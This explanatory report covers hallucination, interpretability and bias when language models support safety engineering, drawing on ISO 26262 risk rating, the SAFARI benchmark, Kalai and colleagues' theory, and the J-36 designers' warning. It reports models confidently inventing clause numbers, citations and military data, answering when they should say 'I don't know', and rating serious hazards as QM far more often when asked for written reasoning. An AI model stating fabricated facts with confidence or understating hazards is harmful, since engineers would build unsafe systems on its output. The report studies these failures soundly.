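# Hallucination, limited interpretability and bias when language models support safety-critical engineering decisions

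## Where language models are used in safety engineering

Safety engineering means finding out how a machine or plant could harm people and designing it so that harm is acceptably unlikely. Makers of cars, aircraft, chemical plants, nuclear reactors and medical devices all do it. Most of the work happens in documents: tables of hazards, risk ratings, written requirements, test records and finally an argument that the system is safe. Engineers have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft and search these documents. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) finds potential uses throughout the engineering of safety-critical systems and describes the models as both a substantial help and a significant source of development risk.

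The risk comes from three weaknesses. Models produce false statements that read like true ones, people cannot reliably find out how a model reached its output, and some of the errors are consistently biased in one direction. In safety work, such an error usually looks minor, such as a missing row in a table or a rating one grade too low. The harm comes later, when engineers build the system to match the faulty table or rating.

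### What a language model is

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. Further training shapes it to follow instructions. In use, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

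That random draw is the main reason the same question can get different answers, because one different early token changes everything after it. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on car-safety work and set the temperature to 0.1 wherever a model allowed it, to reduce this variation. Even at a low temperature, rewording the question, attaching another document or switching to a newer version of the model can change the answer. An engineer who asks twice how hard a runaway car is to control may get two different ratings, each with a fluent explanation.

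### Hazard analysis: the drive motor of an electric car

Becker, Nasser and Attioui (2020) worked through the early stages of a safety project for the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and published the work as *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System*. The system controls an electric car's drive motor. A sensor reads the accelerator pedal, a control module works out how much torque (turning force) the driver wants, and a second controller feeds the motor the current to produce it. They followed ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Their study predates today's language models, so it gives a fair picture of the tasks that engineers now give these models.

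The project starts with hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways the system could cause harm. Becker and colleagues used two methods for it:

- **HAZOP** (hazard and operability study): analysts list everything the system is meant to do and apply guidewords such as "more than intended" or "not requested" to each function. Where a deviation could endanger people, they record a hazard.
- **STPA** (systems theoretic process analysis): analysts treat safety as a problem of control and ask when giving a command, or failing to give it, would be unsafe. They then look for causes, which include flawed software logic and harmful interactions between components as well as broken parts.

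The HAZOP study identified 132 malfunctions across 19 functions, and STPA found 95 ways that 13 commands could be unsafe. For example, the control module might fail to let the brake override the accelerator when the driver presses both pedals at 10 miles per hour or more. Together, the two lists reduce to seven vehicle hazards, including uncontrolled propulsion, loss of power and electric shock.

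An engineer can give a language model a description of a system and ask for possible malfunctions, unsafe commands or a complete HAZOP table. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites published trials of such uses for all the main safety analysis methods. Wu and colleagues tested a narrower task. They gave the model a fault and a driving situation (speed, road layout, weather, nearby traffic) and asked it to describe the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk.

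### Risk rating: how ISO 26262 sets an ASIL

Engineers next decide how much effort each hazard deserves. ISO 26262 calls the identification and rating of hazardous events hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers place the hazard in a specific driving situation and judge how badly people would be hurt (severity), how often cars are in that situation (exposure), and how well the driver or others could still avoid the harm (controllability).

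| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

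The three classes together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A (least strict) to D (strictest). Events rated below A are labelled QM, for "quality management", and the standard imposes no special safety requirements on them. ISO 26262 gives the levels in a table, which for classes of 1 and above is equivalent to adding the three class numbers: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM. *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, by Jama Software, explains that an event with a 0 in any class falls outside the standard's safety process.

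Becker and colleagues rated uncontrolled propulsion at 100 to 130 kilometres per hour in heavy traffic, with good visibility and a good road. They chose E4 for exposure because cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in such conditions, and S3 for severity because the likely crash would deform the passenger compartment. For a rear-wheel-drive car, they chose C3 for controllability because a driver would struggle to bring it under control by braking. These values add up to 10, which gives a rating of D. For a front-wheel-drive car, they judged controllability to be C2, which would lower the rating to C.

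They repeated the exercise for 69 driving and handling situations. The standard requires each hazard to keep its worst rating from any situation, so uncontrolled propulsion became an ASIL D hazard.

Here, the model proposes the three classes, usually with a sentence justifying each. The classes can then be added without a model. Choosing them requires knowledge of traffic, vehicle dynamics and human reactions, and Wu and colleagues found that models were much worse at this than at writing plausible hazard descriptions.

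### Requirements, design, testing and the safety case

Each hazard then becomes a safety goal, a top-level requirement that inherits the hazard's ASIL. For the drive motor, one goal is to prevent unwanted acceleration above a set limit. Becker and colleagues left the limit "to be determined" because it depends on the car. A language model can draft the goal. Wu and colleagues also asked their model for the fault-tolerant time interval, which is roughly how long a fault may last before it becomes dangerous.

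To turn goals into detailed requirements, engineers need to know what could violate those goals. Becker and colleagues used STPA again to identify these causes, and added FMEA. Many other projects use fault trees.

- **FMEA** (failure mode and effects analysis) works upward from the parts: analysts list the ways each component or function can fail and trace the effect of each failure on the whole system. A full FMEA also scores how severe each effect is, how likely its cause is and how likely existing controls are to detect it.
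- **A fault tree** works downward from one unwanted event, such as "motor delivers torque without a request", and splits it into causes joined by "and" or "or". With failure rates for the causes at the bottom, engineers can calculate how probable the event at the top is.

For the drive motor, FMEA yielded 30 failure modes with 90 causes, and STPA yielded 1,048 possible causes of unsafe commands. Becker and colleagues wrote 202 example requirements based on these results, the standard's guidelines and industry practice. One requires the control module to detect any single hardware fault that could violate a safety goal and to respond within the time interval. Much of the appeal of language models at this stage comes from the volume of work. Engineers ask them to fill in FMEA rows, suggest branches for a fault tree, draft requirements and trace each requirement back to its hazard.

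The NHTSA study ends there, before anyone designs a particular car. In a real project, hardware and software teams next decide how to meet the requirements, for example with duplicate pedal sensors or a second processor that checks the first. A model may write or review code and compare design options at this stage. Testers then inject faults to confirm that the car reaches a safe state in time, and a model can draft test cases from the requirements or summarise the logs. Finally, the team assembles the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. A model can draft the argument and match each claim to a test report or analysis. The hazard list and ratings reappear in the safety case, and the rest of it depends on them.

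### Hallucination, interpretability and bias

The drive motor also serves to separate the three weaknesses. Suppose an engineer asks a model to rate uncontrolled propulsion on a wet road.

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For example, the answer might describe a second pedal sensor that cross-checks the first, when the design has only one. The engineer can find this error by checking the design documents. An *omission* occurs when the model leaves out something that a correct answer needed, such as the wet road. Checking the answer sentence by sentence will not reveal an omission, because every sentence may be true.

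*Interpretability* is the degree to which people can find out how a model reached an output. Suppose a model answers C2 and explains that the driver has enough distance to brake. Even if the rating is correct, the engineer cannot tell from the text whether braking distance affected it, or whether C2 just tends to accompany descriptions worded like this one. Researchers use the term *faithfulness* for the match between a model's stated reasoning and the real source of its answer.

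*Bias* is error that leans consistently in one direction. Suppose a model rates how easy a car is to control in 200 situations. If most of its errors make the car seem easier to control than it is, the ratings are biased, and the finished design will have too little protection. Ratings that are too high about as often as they are too low are unreliable but unbiased. Each rating may look plausible on its own, so bias becomes visible only when someone compares many ratings with reliable ones from another source.

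### Current use

The clearest evidence of everyday use comes from nuclear power. In 2026 the operators of nearly all 94 US reactors were offered AI tools and most accepted, according to an October IEEE Spectrum report quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). One of the tools is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched in August after a six-month pilot. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes its two parts. The first answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The second searches records of past plant events by meaning, whereas older search tools match keywords. Atomic Canyon trained the underlying search models on more than 53 million pages of data from the US nuclear regulator.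 A competing supplier, Nuclearn, reports more than 65 US partners, and its products help staff file government paperwork and look up how a plant solved similar problems in the past.

None of these tools runs a reactor. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to remain involved in plant operation for a very long time, according to *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. But a search result can shape an engineering decision. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) lists better-informed decisions and problem-solving among NIVA's purposes. An engineer who asks whether a valve has failed the same way before will plan differently if the answer omits the relevant record. Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions also plan tools for risk and design analysis, including one that would assess proposed changes to a plant, according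 to Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*.

Much of this information comes from the suppliers, and the number of plants that accepted a tool does not show how often a safety decision rests on its output. In the car industry, most publicly documented uses are trials. Siddique writes that teams increasingly rely on models to generate fault trees and fill in FMEA tables, and that some vendors and consultants advertise 60 to 80 percent less certification effort, but does not say how many projects are involved.

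### Why the work is hard to check

Language models advanced quickly at programming partly because programs are easy to test. Siddique presents the results as clear-cut, since code either compiles or doesn't and tests either pass or fail. This slightly overstates the case, because a program can pass every test and still contain a fatal flaw. But a failed test is a definite sign of error, while no comparable test shows which hazards are missing from a hazard list, because there is no complete list to check it against. Some failure modes come to light only through accidents, years after the design is final, and companies often keep their incident records private for fear of liability.

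Ratings also depend on context, so a model's rating can't be checked unless the model states the context too. In Siddique's example, an unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot is minor in a supervised factory cell, serious in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of a person with dementia who may not respond to a warning. Becker and colleagues rated uncontrolled propulsion by the drive motor D in general, but B for features that work only at standstill, such as the one that stops a car from rolling backward on a hill, because any impact would happen at low speed.

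Experts also disagree with one another. Siddique asserts, without measurements, that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for one system, though trees of different shapes could still contain the same important causes. Becker and colleagues provide firmer evidence. Their analysts disagreed on the ASIL for two of the seven hazards, insufficient propulsion and insufficient deceleration, and the team attributed this to missing data. Crash databases can inform severity, but exposure figures would have to come from recordings of everyday driving, and the team found no public statistics on controllability.

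Two engineers who independently reviewed the cases for Wu and colleagues did agree on about 90 percent of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest. But the two had trained together on borderline examples and were reviewing the results of earlier expert workshops on a single type of malfunction, all of which probably raised the figure. Shared guidance can also reduce disagreement. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) offers a method and example results for systems that control a car's motion.

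Part of a risk rating has a right answer. Wu and colleagues checked that every combination of severity, exposure and controllability in their data led to the correct ASIL, and any company can run the same check on a model's output. The check does not catch a wrong controllability class, because the ASIL is still correct for the classes used to determine it.

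## Why language models state false things with confidence

A language model learns to produce text that resembles its training text, and a false sentence can resemble it as closely as a true one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each answer was a bare date, as a correct one would have been, so the wording gave no sign that the model was guessing.

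### Pretraining: why some errors are unavoidable at first

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token and produces a base model. Kalai and colleagues proved that a well-trained base model will make certain kinds of error even if every sentence in its training text is true.

Their proof links two tasks: writing a statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. To measure judging, they define a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The base model itself acts as the judge. A statement passes if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. The result is:

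generation error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − V/E − δ

- **Generation error rate** is the probability that a statement the model writes is false.
- **Judging error rate** is the share of test items that land on the wrong side of the threshold.
- **V and E** are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and false. For birthdays, V/E is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
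- **δ** (delta) measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the real text that those statements make up.

The factor of 2 arises because the judge can fail in two ways, and both produce false output. Suppose it passes a tenth of all falsehoods. Each of these has a probability above 1/E, so the model writes one of them at least a tenth of the time. Suppose it also rejects true statements that make up a tenth of the real text. About a tenth of a well-calibrated model's output still falls below the threshold. Nearly all of that output is false, because there are few true statements and each one below the threshold has a low probability. Together, the two failures make about a fifth of the model's output false. The judging error rate is only a tenth because it averages the error rates on the two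 halves of the test.

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training optimizes for such improvements. Kalai and colleagues also cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, in which the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

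The facts a language model gets wrong are mostly those that follow no pattern and rarely appear in the training text. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many pages give it. A model has no basis for stating a fact that is missing from the training text, and the number of facts that appear exactly once helps to estimate how many are missing. This reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the plants in a botanist's collection belong to species collected only once, the chance that the next plant will be a new species is also about a fifth. Similarly, if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections from this minimum, and they shrink as the training data grows and as the number of possible wrong answers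 rises.

The same probably applies to much of what safety engineers look up, although this is an inference, as Kalai and colleagues did not test engineering facts. Clause numbers are close to arbitrary, since the wording of a requirement does not reveal whether it is in clause 7.4.3 or 7.4.8 of a standard. A model can estimate the fatigue limit of an uncommon alloy from similar alloys, but the exact value after a particular heat treatment may appear in only one data sheet. The ISO 26262 table that turns three classes into an ASIL is more like Einstein's birthday, because many guides reproduce it. An engineer who tests a model on well-known clauses will therefore learn little about how it performs on obscure ones.

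Risk ratings need a different version of the theorem because they have few possible wrong answers, so V/E is no longer small. For a multiple-choice question with C options and one right answer, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate is at least 2 × (1 − 1/C) times the lowest judging error rate that any model of the same type could reach. For the four controllability classes, the multiplier would be 1.5. A type of model that cannot distinguish "normally controllable" from "difficult to control" will therefore have a predictable minimum error rate, however well developers train it.

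Some errors have causes other than a missing fact. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spells the word first and counts one D. Similar errors could affect part numbers and equipment tags. Base models also repeat mistakes in their training text, which for engineering would include values from superseded editions of a standard.

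None of this proves that finished products must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, and the bound allows this because the program is not designed to match the distribution of real text, so its δ is large. Whether a finished product has the same errors as its base model therefore depends on what developers do after pretraining.

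### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allows partial credit on a ten-point scale, but a fair answer containing a hallucination may still score higher than "I don't know".

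They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence, p, exceeds the threshold, t. For t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points.

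| Chance of being right | Expected score, usual grading | Expected score, 9-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −4.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Under the usual grading, guessing scores higher on average than answering "I don't know" at every confidence level in the table. With the penalty for wrong answers, a model that is 80 percent sure does better by abstaining. Some exams for people also penalize wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

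The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. If a model is 95 percent confident but right only 70 percent of the time, it will answer and lose 2 points on average, because 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2. Someone also has to choose the threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake causes, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as each question includes one. A safety engineer is better placed to choose a threshold, since a wrong pressure limit and a wrong publication date deserve different penalties.

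The arithmetic is correct, but it is less certain how much of today's hallucination it explains. Kalai and colleagues support their account with a theorem and a survey of benchmarks, but they did not compare otherwise identical models trained under the two scoring rules. Developers also use training methods that reduce some false statements, such as common misconceptions, so some of the pressure on models works against hallucination.

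### How a network settles on answering

Both parts of this account treat the model as a black box. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network to find out why models answer questions they should decline.

Current language models consist of a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the result. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total. After the last layer, the network converts the total into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit makes the token more probable.

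Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tokens into two groups: those that begin an admission of ignorance, such as "I don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and all the rest. Just before the model writes its first word, they compare the top score in each group:

Δ = (highest score among tokens that begin an answer) − (highest score among tokens that begin an abstention)

The model is set to answer if this margin is zero or above and to abstain if it is below zero. In one example, the small model Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on a question with no answer. By the standard conversion from scores to probabilities, that makes the leading answer token about 26 times as likely as the leading abstention token.

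The researchers tested ten models from five families, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They used three collections of questions. The first contains questions with no definite answer, the second pairs questions with passages that may not contain the answer, and the third contains questions that require several documents, one of which the researchers may have removed. The last two resemble a common engineering situation, in which someone asks about a manual or test report and the relevant page is missing.

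The sign of the margin matched what the models then did in 97.6 percent of cases. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81 percent of the time. But the models were still set to answer 27 percent of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11 percent for the best model to 41 percent for the worst.

To find the parts of the network responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable dial to every head and MLP that could scale its output between zero and full strength. They tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, once with added pressure to open every dial and once with pressure to close them. Parts whose dials stayed open despite pressure to close promote answering, while those whose dials stayed closed despite pressure to open promote abstention. Most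 dials followed the pressure, which indicated that their parts were irrelevant to the choice. The remaining parts, which the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit, made up between 2 and 12 percent of each network.

Across the models, parts that promote answering act in earlier layers and build up a lead, while parts that promote abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse it. Making the answer-promoting parts ten times stronger almost eliminated refusals of answerable questions, but strengthening the abstention-promoting parts, even a thousandfold, barely reduced the number of unsupported answers.

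In these cases, the network often held a usable signal that the question had no answer, but it answered anyway. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. This means the model could improve without learning any new facts. They used the circuit's activity to train a small add-on that decides better when to abstain.

It is not yet known whether the largest commercial models contain the same circuit. The ten models are far smaller, although the add-on also helped with models of 27 to 35 billion parameters. The margin also reflects only the model's state just before the first word, whereas many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. That reasoning could change the outcome, but Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier evaluations of leading models that found neither larger size nor longer reasoning reliably fixed the problem.

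### How often current models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing in the largest commercial models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of 3,000 open-answer questions on business, law, health, the humanities, software, and science and engineering. The models answer without search or other tools. The test's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

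Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates, at 4 percent each. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons. Other leading models guess far more often. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 percent at maximum effort when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it in September. That figure is not strictly comparable with Google's, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

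The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 51 percent does not mean that 51 percent of its answers are false. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the test overall, answered 79 percent of the questions correctly at maximum effort and had a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so these figures imply about 12 wrong answers in every 100 questions and 9 partial answers or refusals. Its hallucination rate would then be 12 out of 21, or about 57 percent, even though only about one in eight of its definite answers was wrong.

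A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. The very small model LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. An engineer needs both accuracy, which indicates how often the model will be useful, and the hallucination rate, which indicates what it tends to do when it does not know the answer.

Models have improved quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when it launched the test in November 2025, even the best models were right only slightly more often than wrong. GPT-6 Astra's 51 percent was a sharp fall from the 92 percent the firm reported for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

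Scoring has also begun to change. The firm's overall ranking of models now gives 10 percent of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5 percent to a low hallucination rate, so at least one prominent ranking rewards models for declining to answer rather than answering wrongly. The separate net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, as the rule of Kalai and colleagues does when t = 0.5, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Most engineers would want a much higher threshold for a clause in a safety requirement.

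These rates are for models answering from memory. A tool that searches a company's records before answering should do better on facts those records contain. It can still go wrong when the records lack the answer, as Nguyen and colleagues' results on incomplete passages suggest.

### What false statements look like in engineering

The form of a model's guess depends on what the engineer asked for. Suppose an engineer asks which clause of ISO 26262 sets the fault-tolerant time interval for unwanted motor torque. No clause does, because the value depends on the car, but a model might still supply a clause number and a figure in milliseconds, both in the style of the standard. An invented clause is easy to catch if the number does not exist, but harder if the number belongs to a real clause on a related subject, because the table of contents will seem to confirm it.

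*False citations* arise in a similar way. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. One named a thesis on boosting and online algorithms, another a thesis on algebraic methods from Harvard, and the third a thesis on learning and games from MIT. All three titles were plausible for a computer scientist, but every title and year was wrong. In safety engineering, a model might similarly cite a test report that nobody wrote, with a number that fits the company's filing system. Such a citation is especially harmful in a safety case, where the reference stands in for the evidence.

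*Misread acronyms* can lead a model to write an accurate paragraph about the wrong subject. In car development, SIL can mean "safety integrity level" or "software in the loop", a way of testing code against a simulated vehicle. ESD means "emergency shutdown" in a chemical plant and "electrostatic discharge" in electronics. Researchers call a statement that conflicts with the material in the prompt an intrinsic hallucination, and one that conflicts with the training data or the outside world an extrinsic one. A misread acronym usually causes the intrinsic kind, so the engineer has to check the paragraph against the project's own documents. A reference book would confirm the paragraph's facts without showing that it covers the wrong subject.

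Aircraft designers have given the most detailed warning about *wrong values*. In August 2026, news outlets reported that engineers at the Chengdu institute behind China's J-20 and J-36 fighters were concerned about models inventing military data. MiGFlug's *China’s J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat* (2026) traces the reports to a paper by Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer at the institute, published in the journal *Information Studies: Theory & Application* on 20 June 2026. Zhang considers the models useful for sifting large volumes of data but warns that they can make up an aircraft's length, payload, speed or combat radius and give wrong radar ranges and frequency bands.

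The frequency band matters because designers shape and coat a stealth aircraft to avoid detection by particular radars. MiGFlug points out that a wrong band could produce an aircraft designed to evade a radar that does not exist, while remaining visible to the real one. *Галлюцинации ИИ добрались до военной авиации* (Antipov, 2026), an account of the same warning on a Russian security site, explains that such errors are hard to spot because the number may be plausible, the technical terms correct and the explanation coherent.

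Antipov also describes errors that go beyond a single wrong figure. A model may recommend a material for a part whose repeated loads exceed the material's fatigue limit, or propose a manoeuvre that the aircraft cannot perform. Each number could be right while the conclusion is wrong, so someone has to redo the calculation as well as look up the numbers. In intelligence work, a model may report bases or military units that do not exist.

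The warning shows which kinds of mistake worry these designers, but neither account gives an error rate. The radar example still fits the mechanism well, because armed forces keep the true figures for their radars secret and what the public can read is often estimate or speculation. The right answer to many such questions would be "I don't know", which most benchmarks have not rewarded.

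## How accurate models are at hazard analysis and risk rating

The most detailed evidence on risk rating comes from SAFARI, which Wu and colleagues built from 3,000 cases that certified safety engineers had worked through for real car projects. Every case concerns the same malfunction, a drive system that produces unrequested force or torque, and only the driving situation varies. Wu and colleagues set aside 1,000 cases for the test.

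The nine models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model answered directly in one version of the test and wrote out its reasoning first in the other, making 18 configurations. Every prompt contained three solved cases from the rest of the data. These cases help the models substantially, and a company that has never analysed this malfunction would have none to include.

### Risk ratings

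Wu and colleagues measured the ratings mainly by macro-F1. The measure starts from two shares, given here for ASIL C:

- **Precision** is the share of the model's C ratings that are correct.
- **Recall** is the share of the true C cases that the model rates C.

The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each rating, weighted equally. A perfect model scores 1. The equal weights matter because most cases usually fall under a few ratings. Suppose 60 of 100 cases are rated QM and the rest are split among A, B and C. A program that always answers QM is right 60 percent of the time. Its F1 is 0.75 for QM and 0 for the other three ratings, so its macro-F1 is 0.19.

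GPT-5.5 had the best ASIL score in SAFARI, 0.261, when it answered directly, and it chose the right ASIL in 41.5 percent of cases. The two engineers who reviewed the cases agreed on about 90 percent of the annotations, so disagreement among experts can't explain an error rate that high.

Wu and colleagues also wrote a short set of fixed rules to see how far a program without a language model would get:

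- **Severity** is S3 if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. Otherwise it depends on the difference in speed between the two vehicles, from S0 for no difference to S3 for 30 kilometres per hour or more.
- **Exposure** is E4 on urban roads and highways and E3 when parking, and one class lower in bad weather or poor visibility.
- **Controllability** is C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is within the safe distance, and C0 in all other cases.

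These rules leave out most of what an engineer would consider and can never produce C1 or C3. They still scored higher than many of the model configurations.

| Macro-F1 for | Fixed rules | Best model configuration | Configurations that scored below the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 of 18 |
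| ASIL | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 of 18 |

A language model can fluently justify a risk rating that is no better than one from rules that take a few lines of code. The comparison doesn't make those rules a good way to rate risk.

### The effect of written reasoning

Asking the models to reason step by step made the most dangerous kind of error much more common. The models rated QM 14.9 percent of the cases that the experts had rated A, B or C without step-by-step reasoning, and 41.0 percent with it. For cases rated C, the highest rating in SAFARI, the share rose from 10.8 to 39.2 percent. A team that accepted a QM rating for one of these C cases would apply none of the standard's special safety requirements to a hazard that needs the second-strictest set.

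With written reasoning, the overall accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B rose from 23.7 to 53.3 percent, the highest of any configuration. But the ratings in SAFARI are skewed toward QM, so a model that answers QM more often can get more answers right while missing more of the serious hazards. An engineer who evaluates a model on past projects should therefore count false QM ratings separately.

GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 41.5 to 21.4 percent, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.261 to 0.122. Scores for severity and controllability fell for all nine models, to below those of the fixed rules on both. However, estimates of the fault-tolerant time interval improved for eight of the nine.

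This result applies to written reasoning, not to reasoning in general. Some of the models already reason internally before they answer, and Wu and colleagues asked those models for a written explanation as well, partly to give auditors something to examine. This evidence suggests that a company that asks for written explanations for auditing may get worse risk ratings from the models.

### Hazard descriptions

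Wu and colleagues' claim that leading models "generally perform well on hazardous-event generation" is stronger than their scores support.

Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, graded each description from 1 to 5 against the expert's version, and the researchers rescaled the grades to 0–1. For the people at risk, the models scored close to 1 when they answered directly. For the physical consequences, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.626. For the causal chain of the hazardous event and its fit with the driving situation, the best score of any configuration was 0.200, or about 1.8 on the original scale.

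The average of the three grades looks respectable only because one of them, for naming the people at risk, is easy to score well on. The prompt already says which road users are nearby. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.598 across all three grades, but would average about 0.41 without that one.

The models often described the malfunction correctly but left out the circumstances that made it dangerous, such as a bend, a slippery surface, poor visibility or the surrounding traffic. Such descriptions are plausible because they are true of many situations, but they are a poor basis for rating controllability, which depends on the missing circumstances.

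Still, 0.200 probably understates what the models can do. In one published example, the expert describes the car as travelling downhill and the model describes it as on a straight road, but the scenario printed with the example mentions neither detail. If the prompt didn't mention a slope either, the model lost marks for missing a fact it could not have known, though it had no basis for "straight".

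The grading itself could also be too strict. Wu and colleagues compared 180 grades with those of certified engineers and found them closely correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.807 for the causal chain. But lowering every grade by one point would not change this correlation, so it is better evidence for how the models compare than for their absolute scores.

SAFARI has two larger limits. It covers a single malfunction, so it cannot show how models would rate a brake failure or a battery fire. It also predates the current leading models, and none of the nine models it tested came from Anthropic. Newer models would probably do better, but general ability doesn't reliably predict ASIL scores. When the models answered directly, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Qwen3.5-122B scored higher than the larger Qwen3.5-397B.

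### STPA

Tests of language models on STPA are smaller, and most of the published ones used early versions of ChatGPT. Their percentages are out of date, but engineers can still look for the errors these tests found.

One such error occurs at the first step of STPA, identifying losses and hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss, such as a satellite drifting out of its assigned orbit. The presentation *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) describes a user who uploaded the STPA handbook and asked ChatGPT for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. None of the hazards it listed, such as "Thermal Control System Malfunction", met the handbook's definition.

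A broken thermal control system is only one possible cause of a hazard, so an analyst who starts from a list of broken parts has little reason to look for the software flaws and harmful interactions that STPA is also meant to find.

The next step in STPA is to list the unsafe commands, called unsafe control actions. According to Siddique, Charalampidou and colleagues found in 2024 that an expert needed to correct about half of those ChatGPT-4 wrote. An expert could find and fix these errors by reading each entry, but the correction rate does not count any unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 left out.

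Each step of STPA also has to build on the one before. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) compared ChatGPT with Google's Gemini on STPA and on FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, which traces how ordinary variations in different tasks combine. ChatGPT gave fuller answers and kept to the requested format better, but both models failed to build on their own earlier answers, and neither treated the system as a whole. When the steps aren't connected, an analysis can contain a sensible list at every step and still include unsafe commands that don't correspond to any hazard it identified.

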